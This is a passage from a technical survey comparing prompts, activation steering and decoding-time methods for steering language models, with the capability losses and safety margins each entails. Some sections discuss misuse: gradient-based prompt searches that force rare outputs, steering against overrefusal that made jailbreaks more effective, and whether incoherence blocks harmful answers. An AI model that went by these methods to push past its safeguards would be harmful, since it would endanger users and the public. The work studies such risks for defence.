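| α = 2 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 43.9 | 65.5 |

Moderate amplification made the model follow instructions better than the prompt alone did, but it lowered maths accuracy by eight points. In Dong and colleagues' results, acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models, although they write that it remained stable or rose. At α = 2, the assistant rejected more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer.

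Contrasting the prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, instead of a default prompt, largely fixed this. At α = 3, that version refused 62.8% of off-topic questions and accepted 96.2% of on-topic ones. Its effect was almost the same as that of the α = 1 setting in the table, but acceptance fell by three points instead of 26. It did worse on off-topic questions designed to trick the model, refusing 4.8% of them compared with 15.4% for the α = 1 setting.

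Amplification also made accuracy less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's strict accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% at α = 1.

A second comparison favours decoding-time control even more strongly but is harder to apply to a chatbot. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) raise the logits of words typical of a target style, choosing only among words the model already considers likely. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts for a given reading level, a judge model recognised the intended level 85% of the time with this method and 37% with prompting. But they used the pretrained version, which has no training in following instructions, so prompting was at a disadvantage. Their main tests also didn't measure knowledge or reasoning.

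The missing experiment would compare how much task performance all three methods lose at equal steering effect, using the same instruction-tuned models, target behaviours and protected tasks. SteerScope could provide most of the tests. Including Dong and colleagues' amplification would be especially informative, because it starts from the same prompt that the activation methods failed to beat. The results would show whether a deployer who needs a stronger effect than that prompt can achieve should amplify the prompt or use a vector. The comparison should also report how much computation each method uses, since amplification requires about twice as much as ordinary generation.

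### Which method to try first

| Need | First method to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add a topic or style with little loss | A prompt written for that purpose | Yang and colleagues found no activation method with a larger effect and smaller composite side effects. Macocco and colleagues also found prompting better for adding concepts. |
| Reduce toxic language | Activation steering | It beat prompting in Macocco and colleagues' tests, but they did not compare the methods at equal loss. |
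| Get a larger effect than a prompt gives | A weak vector added to the prompt | Braun and colleagues found the best balance this way. Sprejer and colleagues had mixed results at one default strength. |
| Get the largest effect, accepting more damage | A learned activation method such as A-PSR | Yang and colleagues measured larger effects than from prompting, with average side effects of 11 to 12 points. |
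| Override a habit from training | Activation steering on the first few tokens | Zhu and Zhu found it stronger than prompting for plain-text answers and for safety. |
| Make a model follow its system prompt more strictly | Amplification with α between 0.5 and 1 | Dong and colleagues recommend this range. Instruction following improved in all five models at α = 1, but some refused many legitimate questions. |
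| Guarantee an output format | Free reasoning, then a mask on the final answer | Nguyen and colleagues found almost no loss from masking a short final answer. |
| Steer a model through a service that returns only text | A prompt, with best-of-N sampling if needed | The other methods need access to logits or hidden states. |

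## Estimating the usable range before deployment

Testing every setting of an instruction layer quickly becomes impossible. Twenty optional sentences in a system prompt make more than a million possible prompts. Before running most of the tests, a deployer may therefore want a rough estimate of how far the model can be steered. The bounds in earlier sections help only a little. The KL bound on task scores is useless for long answers, and the theorems on activation steering can rule out strong settings but cannot show that a weaker one is safe.

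Other methods estimate the range from less testing, and they differ mainly in what they guarantee.

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about one attention layer | The layer's weights | No short prompt can produce certain outputs of that layer |
| Automated search for prompts | The model's gradients and many runs | The outputs it finds are possible, but others may be too |
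| Random sampling of inputs | About a hundred to several thousand runs per context | With a stated confidence, it finds every output that is common enough among those inputs |
| Geometry of the activations | Labelled examples and unsteered runs | Nothing, though it correlates with the steering effect in some tests |
| A curve fitted to weak settings | Full tests at a few strengths | Nothing beyond the strengths tested |

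### Reachable and controllable sets

The first three methods come from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and power grids behaving as intended. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out that engineers did this without fully understanding those systems, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them during operation. They propose treating generative models the same way. But correction works only if some input produces the desired output.

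The *reachable set* of a starting context $x_0$ contains every output that some allowed input can produce from there:

$$R(x_0) = \{y : \text{some allowed input produces } y \text{ from } x_0\}$$

The *controllable set* contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting context. Suppose a deployer wants to set an assistant's formality to low, medium or high. Prompts can produce all three levels after a greeting, medium and high after a complaint, and only high after a legal question. The controllable set is then just "high", the only level reachable from all three contexts.

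Neither set takes capability loss into account. If a prompt makes the assistant informal but ruins its answers, "low" still counts as reachable.

### What a search for prompts can show

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies reachable sets by proving a limit for a single attention layer and then searching for prompts that make whole models produce a chosen word.

The proof uses the fact that an attention layer's output is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and from the rest of the text. The text's contribution usually has a part at right angles to the desired output, and the prompt has to cancel it. If that part has length $\lVert y_\perp\rVert$ when there is no prompt, and each prompt token can cancel at most $c$ of it, then no prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output when

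$$\lVert y_\perp\rVert > k\,c$$

With a length of 6 and $c$ = 0.5, a prompt of 11 tokens or fewer cannot succeed. The theorem does not establish whether longer prompts can. The value of $c$ depends on the layer's weights and the size of the input vectors, and it grows exponentially with the size of the prompt's vectors, so the limit can be very loose.

The theorem also concerns one exact output vector of one layer. A full model has many layers, and many different vectors lead to the same next word, so the theorem does not rule out any word in a real model's answers.

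Bhargava and colleagues took short excerpts from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before an excerpt, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. For prompts of four or more tokens, their search algorithm used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. They tested three early open models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

| Target token | Share of targets reached |
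|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | At least 97% in every model |
| One of the 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% in every model |
| Any token, drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7B |

In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely one. So an output's low probability in ordinary use is poor evidence that nobody can get the model to produce it.

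These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. They also cover only one token, and making "No" the first word of a reply does not ensure that the rest is candid or even coherent.

### Estimating the sets by sampling

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, replace the search with random sampling, which allows a statistical guarantee. Their method needs no access to the model's weights or activations, and the control input can be a prompt, a steering vector or anything else the deployer can vary. It works as follows:

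1. Choose a distribution of starting contexts, a distribution of control inputs and a way to measure the output.
2. Divide the possible measurements into bins. A formality score from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. This coarse-graining is necessary because a model writes discrete text and would never hit every exact score.
3. From one starting context, draw control inputs at random, run the model on each and record which bins its outputs fall into.
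4. Repeat this for many starting contexts, and keep the bins that appear in all of them.

The guarantee for one context is "probably approximately correct". It is approximate because it ignores bins that fewer than a share $p$ of the inputs reach, and probable because it can fail with a chance of up to $\delta$. The derivation is short. If at least a share $p$ of inputs reach a bin, one random input misses it with a probability of at most $1-p$, and $m$ inputs all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

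$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and $m$ must also be at least $N$. The table gives the number of samples for 95% confidence.

| Number of bins | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 368 | 3,688 |
| 10 | 104 | 528 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 | 7,598 |

The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of bins but quickly as the outputs to be detected get rarer. In a toxicity example with eight bins and $p$ = 0.1%, Cheng and colleagues recommend 2,204 samples, but their formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing at least one bin is 88% instead of 5%.

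The formula was also tested on Gemma3-4B, a small open Google model, using 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, 104 samples met the guaranteed 95% confidence level, though about 40 would have been enough.

Estimating the controllable set takes more samples. A bin reachable from fewer than 90% of contexts should be excluded as the number of contexts grows, since the chance that it is reachable from all of 60 sampled contexts is below $0.9^{60}$, or 0.2%. The confidence level also has to hold for all the contexts at once, which requires more samples per context. The paper's settings require about 60 contexts with 200 samples each, or roughly 12,000 conversations.

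This part of the proof has a gap because it assumes that a bin appears in a context's sample only if at least a share $p$ of inputs reach it. Rarer bins can appear too. If 6% of inputs reach a bin in 80% of contexts and 4.5% reach it in the rest, then with $p$ = 5% the bin is reachable from only 80% of contexts and should be excluded. But it has a 99.9% chance of appearing in all 60 samples, so the estimated set can be too large. The gap doesn't affect conclusions about what is missing from the set.

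### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story with a given percentage of formality. A separate model scored the story's formality. If the score did not match the requested percentage, the researchers automatically told the writing model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave it both numbers. Each conversation had up to five turns.

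Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the full formality range, even after five turns of feedback, and all leaned towards formal text. When the prompt included five example sentences with their formality scores, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Examples helped Gemma and Qwen more than feedback did, since one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns without them.

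Feedback also often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it. This is a problem for steering by continual correction, because even telling a model its exact error may not bring it closer.

A model's results on one attribute were a poor guide to its results on another. With examples and feedback, Qwen3-4B covered all of the formality range but only 7% of the range for average word length, where Gemma3-4B covered 61%. Some word lengths may be missing only because of the sampling. The word-length test had 80 bins, so a model that followed every instruction perfectly would put only 1.25% of its outputs in each. That is below $p$ = 5%, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the bins.

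Within the Qwen3 family, models covered more of the formality range as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But a model that can produce many levels of formality can still miss the one the user asked for. On the first attempt without examples, the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

### What the sampling guarantee leaves out

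The two results for Gemma3-4B show how much the guarantee depends on the choice of inputs. Part of the formality range was unreachable with one kind of prompt and reachable with another. Both estimates can be correct, because "unreachable" means that few or no inputs of the sampled kind produce the output. A deployer who changes the prompt template, the starting contexts or the scoring model has to repeat the estimate.

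For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit what an attacker can do. If one input in a thousand produces a dangerous output, 104 random samples have only a 10% chance of including one. Attackers also search for such inputs rather than sampling at random. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts, and the search algorithm in *What's the Magic Word?* found working prompts that random sampling would almost certainly miss. For security, a deployer needs such a search, even though it can prove only that an attack exists, not that none does.

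The experiment measured only the formality of the output. When asked for a story that was 96% formal, Qwen3-4B ended with "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once," which is not a story. The request still counts as a success in the estimate, because the scorer rated near-identical sentences as more than 99% formal, and that is within the tolerance.

### Adding a capability score

Capability loss is a change in a rate, so it must be measured across many answers at each setting. Scoring each answer on two things, such as formality and correctness, would show only which combinations occur. With ten bins for formality and two for correctness, the formula gives a sample size of only 117, but "informal and correct" would count as reachable even if 95% of informal answers were wrong.

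The sampled unit should therefore be a complete setting. For each one, the deployer measures the behavioural effect and the accuracy on every protected task, then records the setting as acceptable if it has at least the desired effect and stays within the capability limit, and as unacceptable otherwise. With these two bins, $p$ = 5% requires 72 random settings. If none of them is acceptable, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of settings in the sampled distribution are acceptable. At 1,500 questions per setting, each protected task requires 108,000 answers.

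Random sampling saves no work when the search is small. In the earlier example, testing all 60 combinations of prompts, multipliers and guidance weights means fewer tests than drawing 72 at random. Sampling becomes worthwhile for larger searches, such as the million prompts made from twenty optional sentences, because the required number of samples does not depend on the number of settings.

Each accuracy figure has sampling error, so the guarantee applies only to the measured loss, and settings close to the limit may be misclassified. If some settings pass, the best of them was still selected for its measured performance, so it has to pass a test on held-out data.

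### Predicting steerability from activations

Building a steering vector already requires running the model on labelled examples, and the resulting hidden states may indicate how well the vector will work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with averaged-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, looking at two properties of the examples.

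*Directional agreement* is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. *Separation* is how clearly the positive and negative examples divide along the steering vector. With means $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ along that line,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

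If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify about 2% of normally distributed examples. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1, and the same cut-off would misclassify 31%.

Both properties predicted a larger steering effect and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Braun (2025) concludes in his longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that vectors fail when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

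The evidence is limited to one model and one fixed steering strength. A more important gap for estimating a capability limit is that the study did not measure performance on other tasks. A well-separated behaviour may be easy to steer, but steering it could still greatly reduce accuracy on those tasks.

A similar measure, the distance between positive and negative examples, failed to predict steering success in a broader test. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge model score its free-form answers. The distance had almost no correlation with the score for the target behaviour (−0.045). This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because they did not divide the distance by the spread of the examples, and they scored the final level of the behaviour instead of the change from an unsteered baseline.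 The type of behaviour was a better guide to the score. Steered answers averaged 91 out of 100 for personality traits but 51 for imitating public figures, a task on which a simple prompt scored 89.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead uses the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into token scores, as if it were the final layer. The paper measures how often the top-scoring token is already the right answer. Across 24 carefully matched concepts in five models, this rate predicted the steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Across five concepts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The behaviours a deployer wants to compare will usually differ in such ways too, and few of them can be expressed in a single token.

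Billa's study accounts for side effects by dividing the steering effect by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. The logit-lens measure predicted this ratio with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. Of the results here, this comes closest to predicting a trade-off, but a small KL divergence on unrelated prompts does not guarantee a small drop in test scores.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that extract directions from a model's activations. It found that crowding was the most useful predictor of steerability, with features harder to steer when their directions lay close to those of others. How often features were active together added little to the prediction. Raj found that the similarity between two vectors is also a very weak predictor of the size of their side effects on each other.

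These measures can help a deployer decide which behaviours or layers to try first, but none of them gives the steering strength at which capability falls below a given limit.

### Variation hidden by the average

An average prediction can be right even when many individual answers go wrong. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the variation between individual answers in detail. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measured steerability, and a negative slope meant steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

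For several behaviours, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. In later experiments by Braun and colleagues, about a third of all inputs did, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. If two thirds of answers shift by +1.25 and the rest by −1, the average shift is +0.5, even though steering has made a third of the answers worse.

Part of the variation came from whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. The favoured letter differed between datasets, so a deployer cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

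The study's results are more encouraging about using a small test to predict a larger one. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts also tended to be easy to steer when the system or user prompts changed, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy in the other (a correlation of 0.77). A quick trial in a few contexts can therefore identify behaviours that are not worth pursuing. However, these correlations are for the steering effect, and the study did not test whether capability loss carries over in the same way.

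### Extrapolating from low strengths

The remaining shortcut is to test a few weak steering settings, fit a curve to the results, and calculate where the curve crosses the capability limit. For activation steering, the curve would be the quadratic loss described earlier, $k s^2$ at strength $s$.

The next table uses invented figures for a model with 80% accuracy and a maximum acceptable loss of three points. The deployer tests strengths 1 to 3, finds that a quadratic with $k$ = 0.12 fits the losses perfectly, and predicts a three-point loss at strength 5. In this example the loss is quadratic as long as the model finishes its answers, but around strength 5 the answers begin to repeat endlessly.

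| Strength | Answers that break down | Predicted loss (points) | Actual loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 5% | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.0 | 41.5 |

At the predicted limit, the model loses more than half its accuracy. Testing strength 4 as well hardly helps, because the new fit puts the limit at 4.8, where the actual loss is about 23 points. The weak settings provide almost no information about the collapse because almost no answers break down there.

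A collapse like this doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Suppose each token has a small chance of sending an answer into an endless loop. In a 500-token answer, if that chance is 0.01% per token, 5% of answers fail. At 0.1%, 39% fail, and at 1%, 99% fail. If each step up in steering strength makes the chance per token ten times higher, two steps are enough to raise the failure rate from 5% to 99%.

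The runaway answers in Bhandari and Wade's experiment showed that real models behave this way. Bas and Novak found that coherence fell sharply as the multiplier increased, while the target behaviour usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Extrapolating the benefit can therefore be as inaccurate as extrapolating the loss. The peak also moved when they changed the number of examples used to build the vector, and more examples allowed stronger steering. A curve fitted to one vector therefore does not apply to a rebuilt one.

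A good fit at low strengths is weak evidence in any case. Tan and colleagues make the related point that a straight line fits almost any continuous function over a short enough distance. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a straight-line approximation for small pushes, but only to suggest possible predictors, and relies on experiments to determine which of them work.

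Sampling error makes the calculation even less reliable. With 1,500 questions and 5% of answers flipping between right and wrong, each measured loss has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the true loss at strengths 1 and 2. Even if the errors at the three strengths were independent, the 95% interval for $k$ would run from about 0.006 to 0.23. The predicted limit could then be anywhere from strength 3.6 to 23.

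The fitted curve is still useful for deciding what to test next. In the example, a deployer could test strength 5 on tasks with long written answers, see the 41-point loss, and then test 4 and 4.5 to find where the loss passes three points.

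## Using the estimate as a safety margin

In the invented example of a collapsing model, the loss passed three points between strengths 4 and 4.5. A deployer could run the assistant at strength 4, where it loses 2.1 points, but a small change in conditions could then make its performance collapse. If a new prompt template made the vector act as if it were 15% stronger, strength 4 would behave like 4.6, which is past the collapse. Strength 3 would behave like 3.45 and still lose less than 2.1 points.

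To rely on strength 3 as a safe setting, the deployer needs to know the capability limit, measure the distance to it, and leave an allowance for conditions that the tests did not cover. If $U$ is the largest plausible loss at the operating point (the far end of its confidence interval) and $A$ is the allowance, the requirement is

$$U + A \le \varepsilon$$

The frozen anti-sycophancy setting from the worked selection passed its held-out test, but its maths loss could plausibly be as large as 2.7 points. The limit is three points, which leaves a margin of only 0.3 points for effects the test didn't measure. Raj's held-out checks used new questions from the same three benchmarks, so they account for sampling error but not for a different kind of task, such as the written maths on which accuracy fell by ten points.

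Near a collapse in performance, a margin measured in points of loss can make a setting look safer than it is. Strength 4 has 0.9 points left before the limit, about half the 1.9 points left at strength 3. Measured in steering strength, though, strength 4 is less than half a step from the limit, while strength 3 is more than a whole step away. A deployer should report the margin in both points and steering strength.

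### Broken tasks and misuse

A margin of this kind protects performance on the deployer's tasks. A separate risk is that someone pushes the model's behaviour too far, for example by getting a support assistant to explain how to make a weapon. The margin against that risk is the size of the smallest push from the model's normal behaviour that produces the harmful answer.

The two margins need different evidence. Capability loss is an average over questions, so a random sample of questions can put an upper limit on it. An attacker needs only one input that works, and neither a failed search nor GenCtrl's random sampling can show that no such input exists.

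Steering can also preserve one margin while shrinking the other. Goyal and Daumé's steering against overrefusal largely preserved general abilities but made jailbreaks more effective. Few researchers would have noticed this, since none of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed included a test of whether related safeguards held up under attack.

A model's breakdown might offer protection, since an incoherent model can't give useful harmful answers. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an experiment that seems to support this. It used vectors contrasting owls with hawks to try to make models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The post defines a "viable steering window" as the range of strengths at which the model gives the wrong answer but can still solve simple Python problems. Smaller models had such a window, but larger ones became incoherent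 before they gave the wrong answer.

Larger models might still be pushed to a wrong answer. The experiment tested only one method, on one factual question and five coding problems, and another method might succeed where this one failed. Braun and colleagues, for example, could not produce coherent toxic summaries with a steering vector alone, but could when they added a prompt.

### One fixed setting under changed conditions

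*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) directly tests how well a steering setting works under new conditions. It keeps the vector, layer and strength fixed while changing the inputs.

They used six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families and four ways of building a vector. One was the averaged difference. Two used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most. The fourth, ITI, trains a classifier to separate positive from negative examples and steers along the separating direction. They scored eight target behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and survival instinct, by the probability of the target answer to a multiple-choice question.

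For each model and method, Ding and colleagues chose the strength with the best overall behavioural score on calibration data. When several strengths scored about equally well, they preferred one from a stable part of the curve to an isolated peak, which is sensible for anyone who wants a safety margin. They then fixed the setting and required it to pass three checks.

| Gate | Requirements |
|---|---|
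| Control | An average target probability of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy on the target behaviour up by at least five points; a variance of at most 0.02 |
| Utility | An average loss of at most two points on four general tests |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the original target probability under every changed condition |

The complete gate results cover only refusal, for averaged-difference vectors and ITI in four of the models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. The averaged-difference vectors passed the utility gate in all four models, while ITI failed it in all four. Only the averaged-difference vector in Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

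#### What the first two gates measured

ITI lowered scores on the general tests by 5 to 11 points, but Ding and colleagues had chosen its strength based only on control. These losses are therefore not evidence against constrained selection, which would have rejected that strength and looked for a weaker one. If the loss was still quadratic at that strength, halving the strength would have cut an 11-point loss to about three points.

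The utility passes are not entirely reassuring either. The gate averages results from four tests, so Qwen2.5-7B passed with an average loss of 1.75 points even though it lost four points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. All four tests are also multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well a model writes long answers.

Some of the control failures depend on where the thresholds are set. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the averaged-difference vector raised the probability of refusal from 0.65 to 0.77. The final probability was high enough, but the increase was too small. In Gemma-7B, the vector raised it from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough increase but left the probability too low. A deployer might find either result acceptable.

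#### New wording, roles and languages

For the robustness gate, Ding and colleagues made six changes. They rebuilt the vector from a tenth of the examples. They added a preamble saying that an AI governance body was evaluating steering vectors, or added a strict rule such as always taking the side of humans. They labelled the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translated the questions into Chinese, and encoded them in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The table shows the percentage of the original refusal probability that remained with averaged-difference vectors.

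| Change | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | 104 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Role preamble | 104 | 115 | 92 | 107 |
| Strict rule | 82 | 100 | 83 | 83 |
| New answer labels | 103 | 103 | 92 | 97 |
| Chinese | 94 | 89 | 85 | 103 |
| Base64 | 66 | 64 | 76 | 83 |

Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight combinations would have passed on robustness instead of one. Each question has two answers, so guessing gives a score of about 0.50, and every steered model scored between 0.46 and 0.51 with Base64. The models probably could not read the encoded questions. Gemma-7B passed because it had the lowest starting score, falling only from 0.58 to 0.48. A setting that drops to 0.50 can keep 80% of its score only if it started at 0.625 or below, but the control gate requires at least 0.70. A model that guesses on Base64 questions will therefore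 fail either the robustness gate or the control gate, however good the vector is.

The robustness score also doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one. The role preamble raised the refusal score of Llama 2 13B Chat from 0.75 to 0.86, but it might have done the same without steering. Suppose translation lowers a steered model's score from 0.75 to 0.68 and the unsteered model's from 0.67 to 0.60. The steered model keeps 91% of its score, but steering adds 0.08 both before and after translation, so its effect hasn't shrunk. To measure the effect of steering, a deployer needs to run the unsteered model under every changed condition too.

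The effect can disappear for the other behaviours. In Llama 2 13B Chat, an averaged-difference vector raised the hallucination score from 0.53 to 0.60, but adding the strict rule lowered it to 0.44. The paper highlights larger drops in Llama 2 7B Chat, but that model's original hallucination scores are identical to its corrigibility scores for every method, which looks like a copying error.

Small differences in these results mean little. The refusal accuracy scores come in steps of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per test and a standard error of about six points for an accuracy near 75%. The benchmark's approach is more useful than its pass rates. A deployer can freeze a setting, list the changes users will actually make, and test each one against an unsteered baseline.

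### Losses in other languages

Ding and colleagues checked whether the intended effect survived the changes, but measured capability loss only under the original conditions. Yang and colleagues measured the effect and some of the losses in new languages. They chose each method's strength on English requests, then used the same strength when they gave the two Gemma-2 models those requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared every steered answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language, so a model's general weakness in Korean, for example, does not count as a loss from steering.

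The intended effect mostly held in the other languages. In the smaller model, a written prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 in English and 1.03 in the other languages. For RePS, the vector trained on preferences, the gains were 0.92 and 0.89. But the answers became less relevant to the request. The next table shows how much relevance was lost to steering, on a scale from 0 to 2. The ratio is the loss in the other languages divided by the loss in English.

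| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other | Ratio | 9B, English | 9B, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| A-PSR | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| RePS | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.7 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Averaged difference | 0.27 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

Among the 13 methods with a clear overall benefit in English on the smaller model, the loss of relevance was larger in Korean for 11 and the loss of fluency for nine. The two methods whose relevance loss shrank also lost some of their intended effect. One of them was FLAS, which trains a separate network to generate the edits. Its gain in concept score fell from 1.06 to 0.47, so its smaller relevance loss probably reflects weaker steering. A deployer who checked only whether the behaviour carried over to Korean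 would miss most of these changes.

### Sizing the allowance

One way these figures suggest to set an allowance is to add the observed increase. On the smaller model, the relevance loss rose by about 4 percentage points of the scale for the written prompt and by 17 for RePS. Both increases exceed a three-point limit, so no setting could pass. But these tests used much stronger steering than such a limit would permit, and the increase will probably be smaller at a weak setting.

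The other way is to assume that the loss grows in proportion. If it grows by a factor $m$, the largest plausible loss in English must satisfy

$$U \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

Dividing a three-point limit by each method's factor lowers the limit in English to 1.7 points for the written prompt (factor 1.8) and 1.3 points for the averaged-difference vector (factor 2.3).

In the worked selection, the maths loss at strength 2 could plausibly be 2.3 points on the selection data. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 4.1, so strength 2 no longer qualifies. At strength 1, the loss could plausibly be 1.5 points, which becomes 2.7 and still qualifies. The steerability budget therefore falls from 17 points to 8. With a factor of 2.3, strength 1 fails too, and the deployer would leave the model unsteered.

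Much of that last failure comes from sampling error, because the measured loss at strength 1 was only 0.5 points. Testing more questions would reduce this error. If the measured loss and the share of flipped answers stayed the same, using about 2,400 questions instead of 1,500 would lower the largest plausible loss to 1.3 points, which is just low enough to pass.

The factor is a rough guess because relevance to a request is a different measure from accuracy in maths, and both models come from the same family and date from 2024. The average over four languages can also hide a large loss in one of them. If the written prompt lost 0.11 in three languages and 0.46 in the fourth, the average would still be 0.20, but the factor for the fourth language would be 4.2. These results also don't show how much to allow for longer conversations or unfamiliar subjects.

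For these reasons, an allowance is a poor substitute for a test the deployer could run. An assistant that will serve Korean customers should meet the three-point limit on Korean questions, measured against the unsteered model's score on the same questions. Until that test exists, the factor is useful as a warning that a setting close to the limit in English will probably exceed it in other languages.

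### Combining a prompt, a vector and a decoding rule

If a prompt, a vector and a guidance weight each have a steerability budget of 17 points at a three-point loss limit, using them together won't necessarily give an effect of 51 points, and the loss may be well over three points.

The effects of the prompt and the vector may overlap. In the early sycophancy experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the prompt to the vector lowered the score by only one more point.

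The losses may add up to more than their sum. As a rough model, let the prompt shift the logits by $a$ and the vector shift them by $b$, and let the loss grow with the squared length of the total shift:

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot b$$

If a prompt and a steering vector each lower task performance by three points on their own, using both lowers it by six points when their shifts are at right angles and by 12 when the shifts are identical. If the shifts are exactly opposite, they cancel, leaving no loss and no steering effect. A prompt and a vector aimed at the same behaviour probably share part of their direction, so the combined loss would be between six and 12 points.

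A guidance weight multiplies the other interventions rather than adding to them. If the software applies the vector only in the run with the system prompt, guidance amplifies the vector too. At γ = 2, the vector's shift doubles and, under the quadratic pattern, its loss quadruples. If the software applies the vector in the runs with and without the system prompt, most of the shift cancels out of the difference between them, and the shift stays roughly its original size. The same nominal settings can therefore cause very different losses, depending on which runs receive the vector.

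Combinations can also work better than their parts. Miehling and colleagues combined a method that directs the model's attention with one that controls its output during decoding. On TruthfulQA, the combination could balance truthfulness and informativeness better than either method alone, though this result covers only one task and one very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites research in which several fixed-strength vectors worked together when their layers and strengths were compatible. Its own method leaves the vectors unchanged and trains only the gates that control them.

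To decide whether to release a combination, the deployer needs the accuracy of the unsteered model and of the complete setting on the same questions. If the combination fails, running all eight on-off combinations of the three parts can locate the problem. For the prompt and the vector, the extra loss from using them together is

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{prompt}} - L_{\text{vector}}$$

If the prompt alone loses 1.0 point, the vector alone 1.2 and the two together 3.6, then $I$, the extra loss from combining them, is 1.4 points. Weakening either part should then reduce its own loss and some of the extra loss. Calculating $I$ takes four accuracy scores, while an ordinary comparison takes two, so if the scores' errors were independent, it would need about twice as many questions for the same precision. Any weaker combination the deployer finds needs its own held-out test, including any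 new languages and prompt templates.

### Keeping a record and measuring again

A margin applies only to the setting and conditions the deployer tested, so both belong in a release record. The entries below are for an invented assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with 16-bit weights |
| Instruction layer | Full system prompt; vector file, layer 14, strength 1, applied to every generated token; temperature 0.7, no guidance |
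| Limit | Three points on each protected task, in each language |
| Results | Steered and unsteered held-out scores, with intervals and numbers of questions |
| Distance | Points left before the limit, and the next strength that exceeded it |
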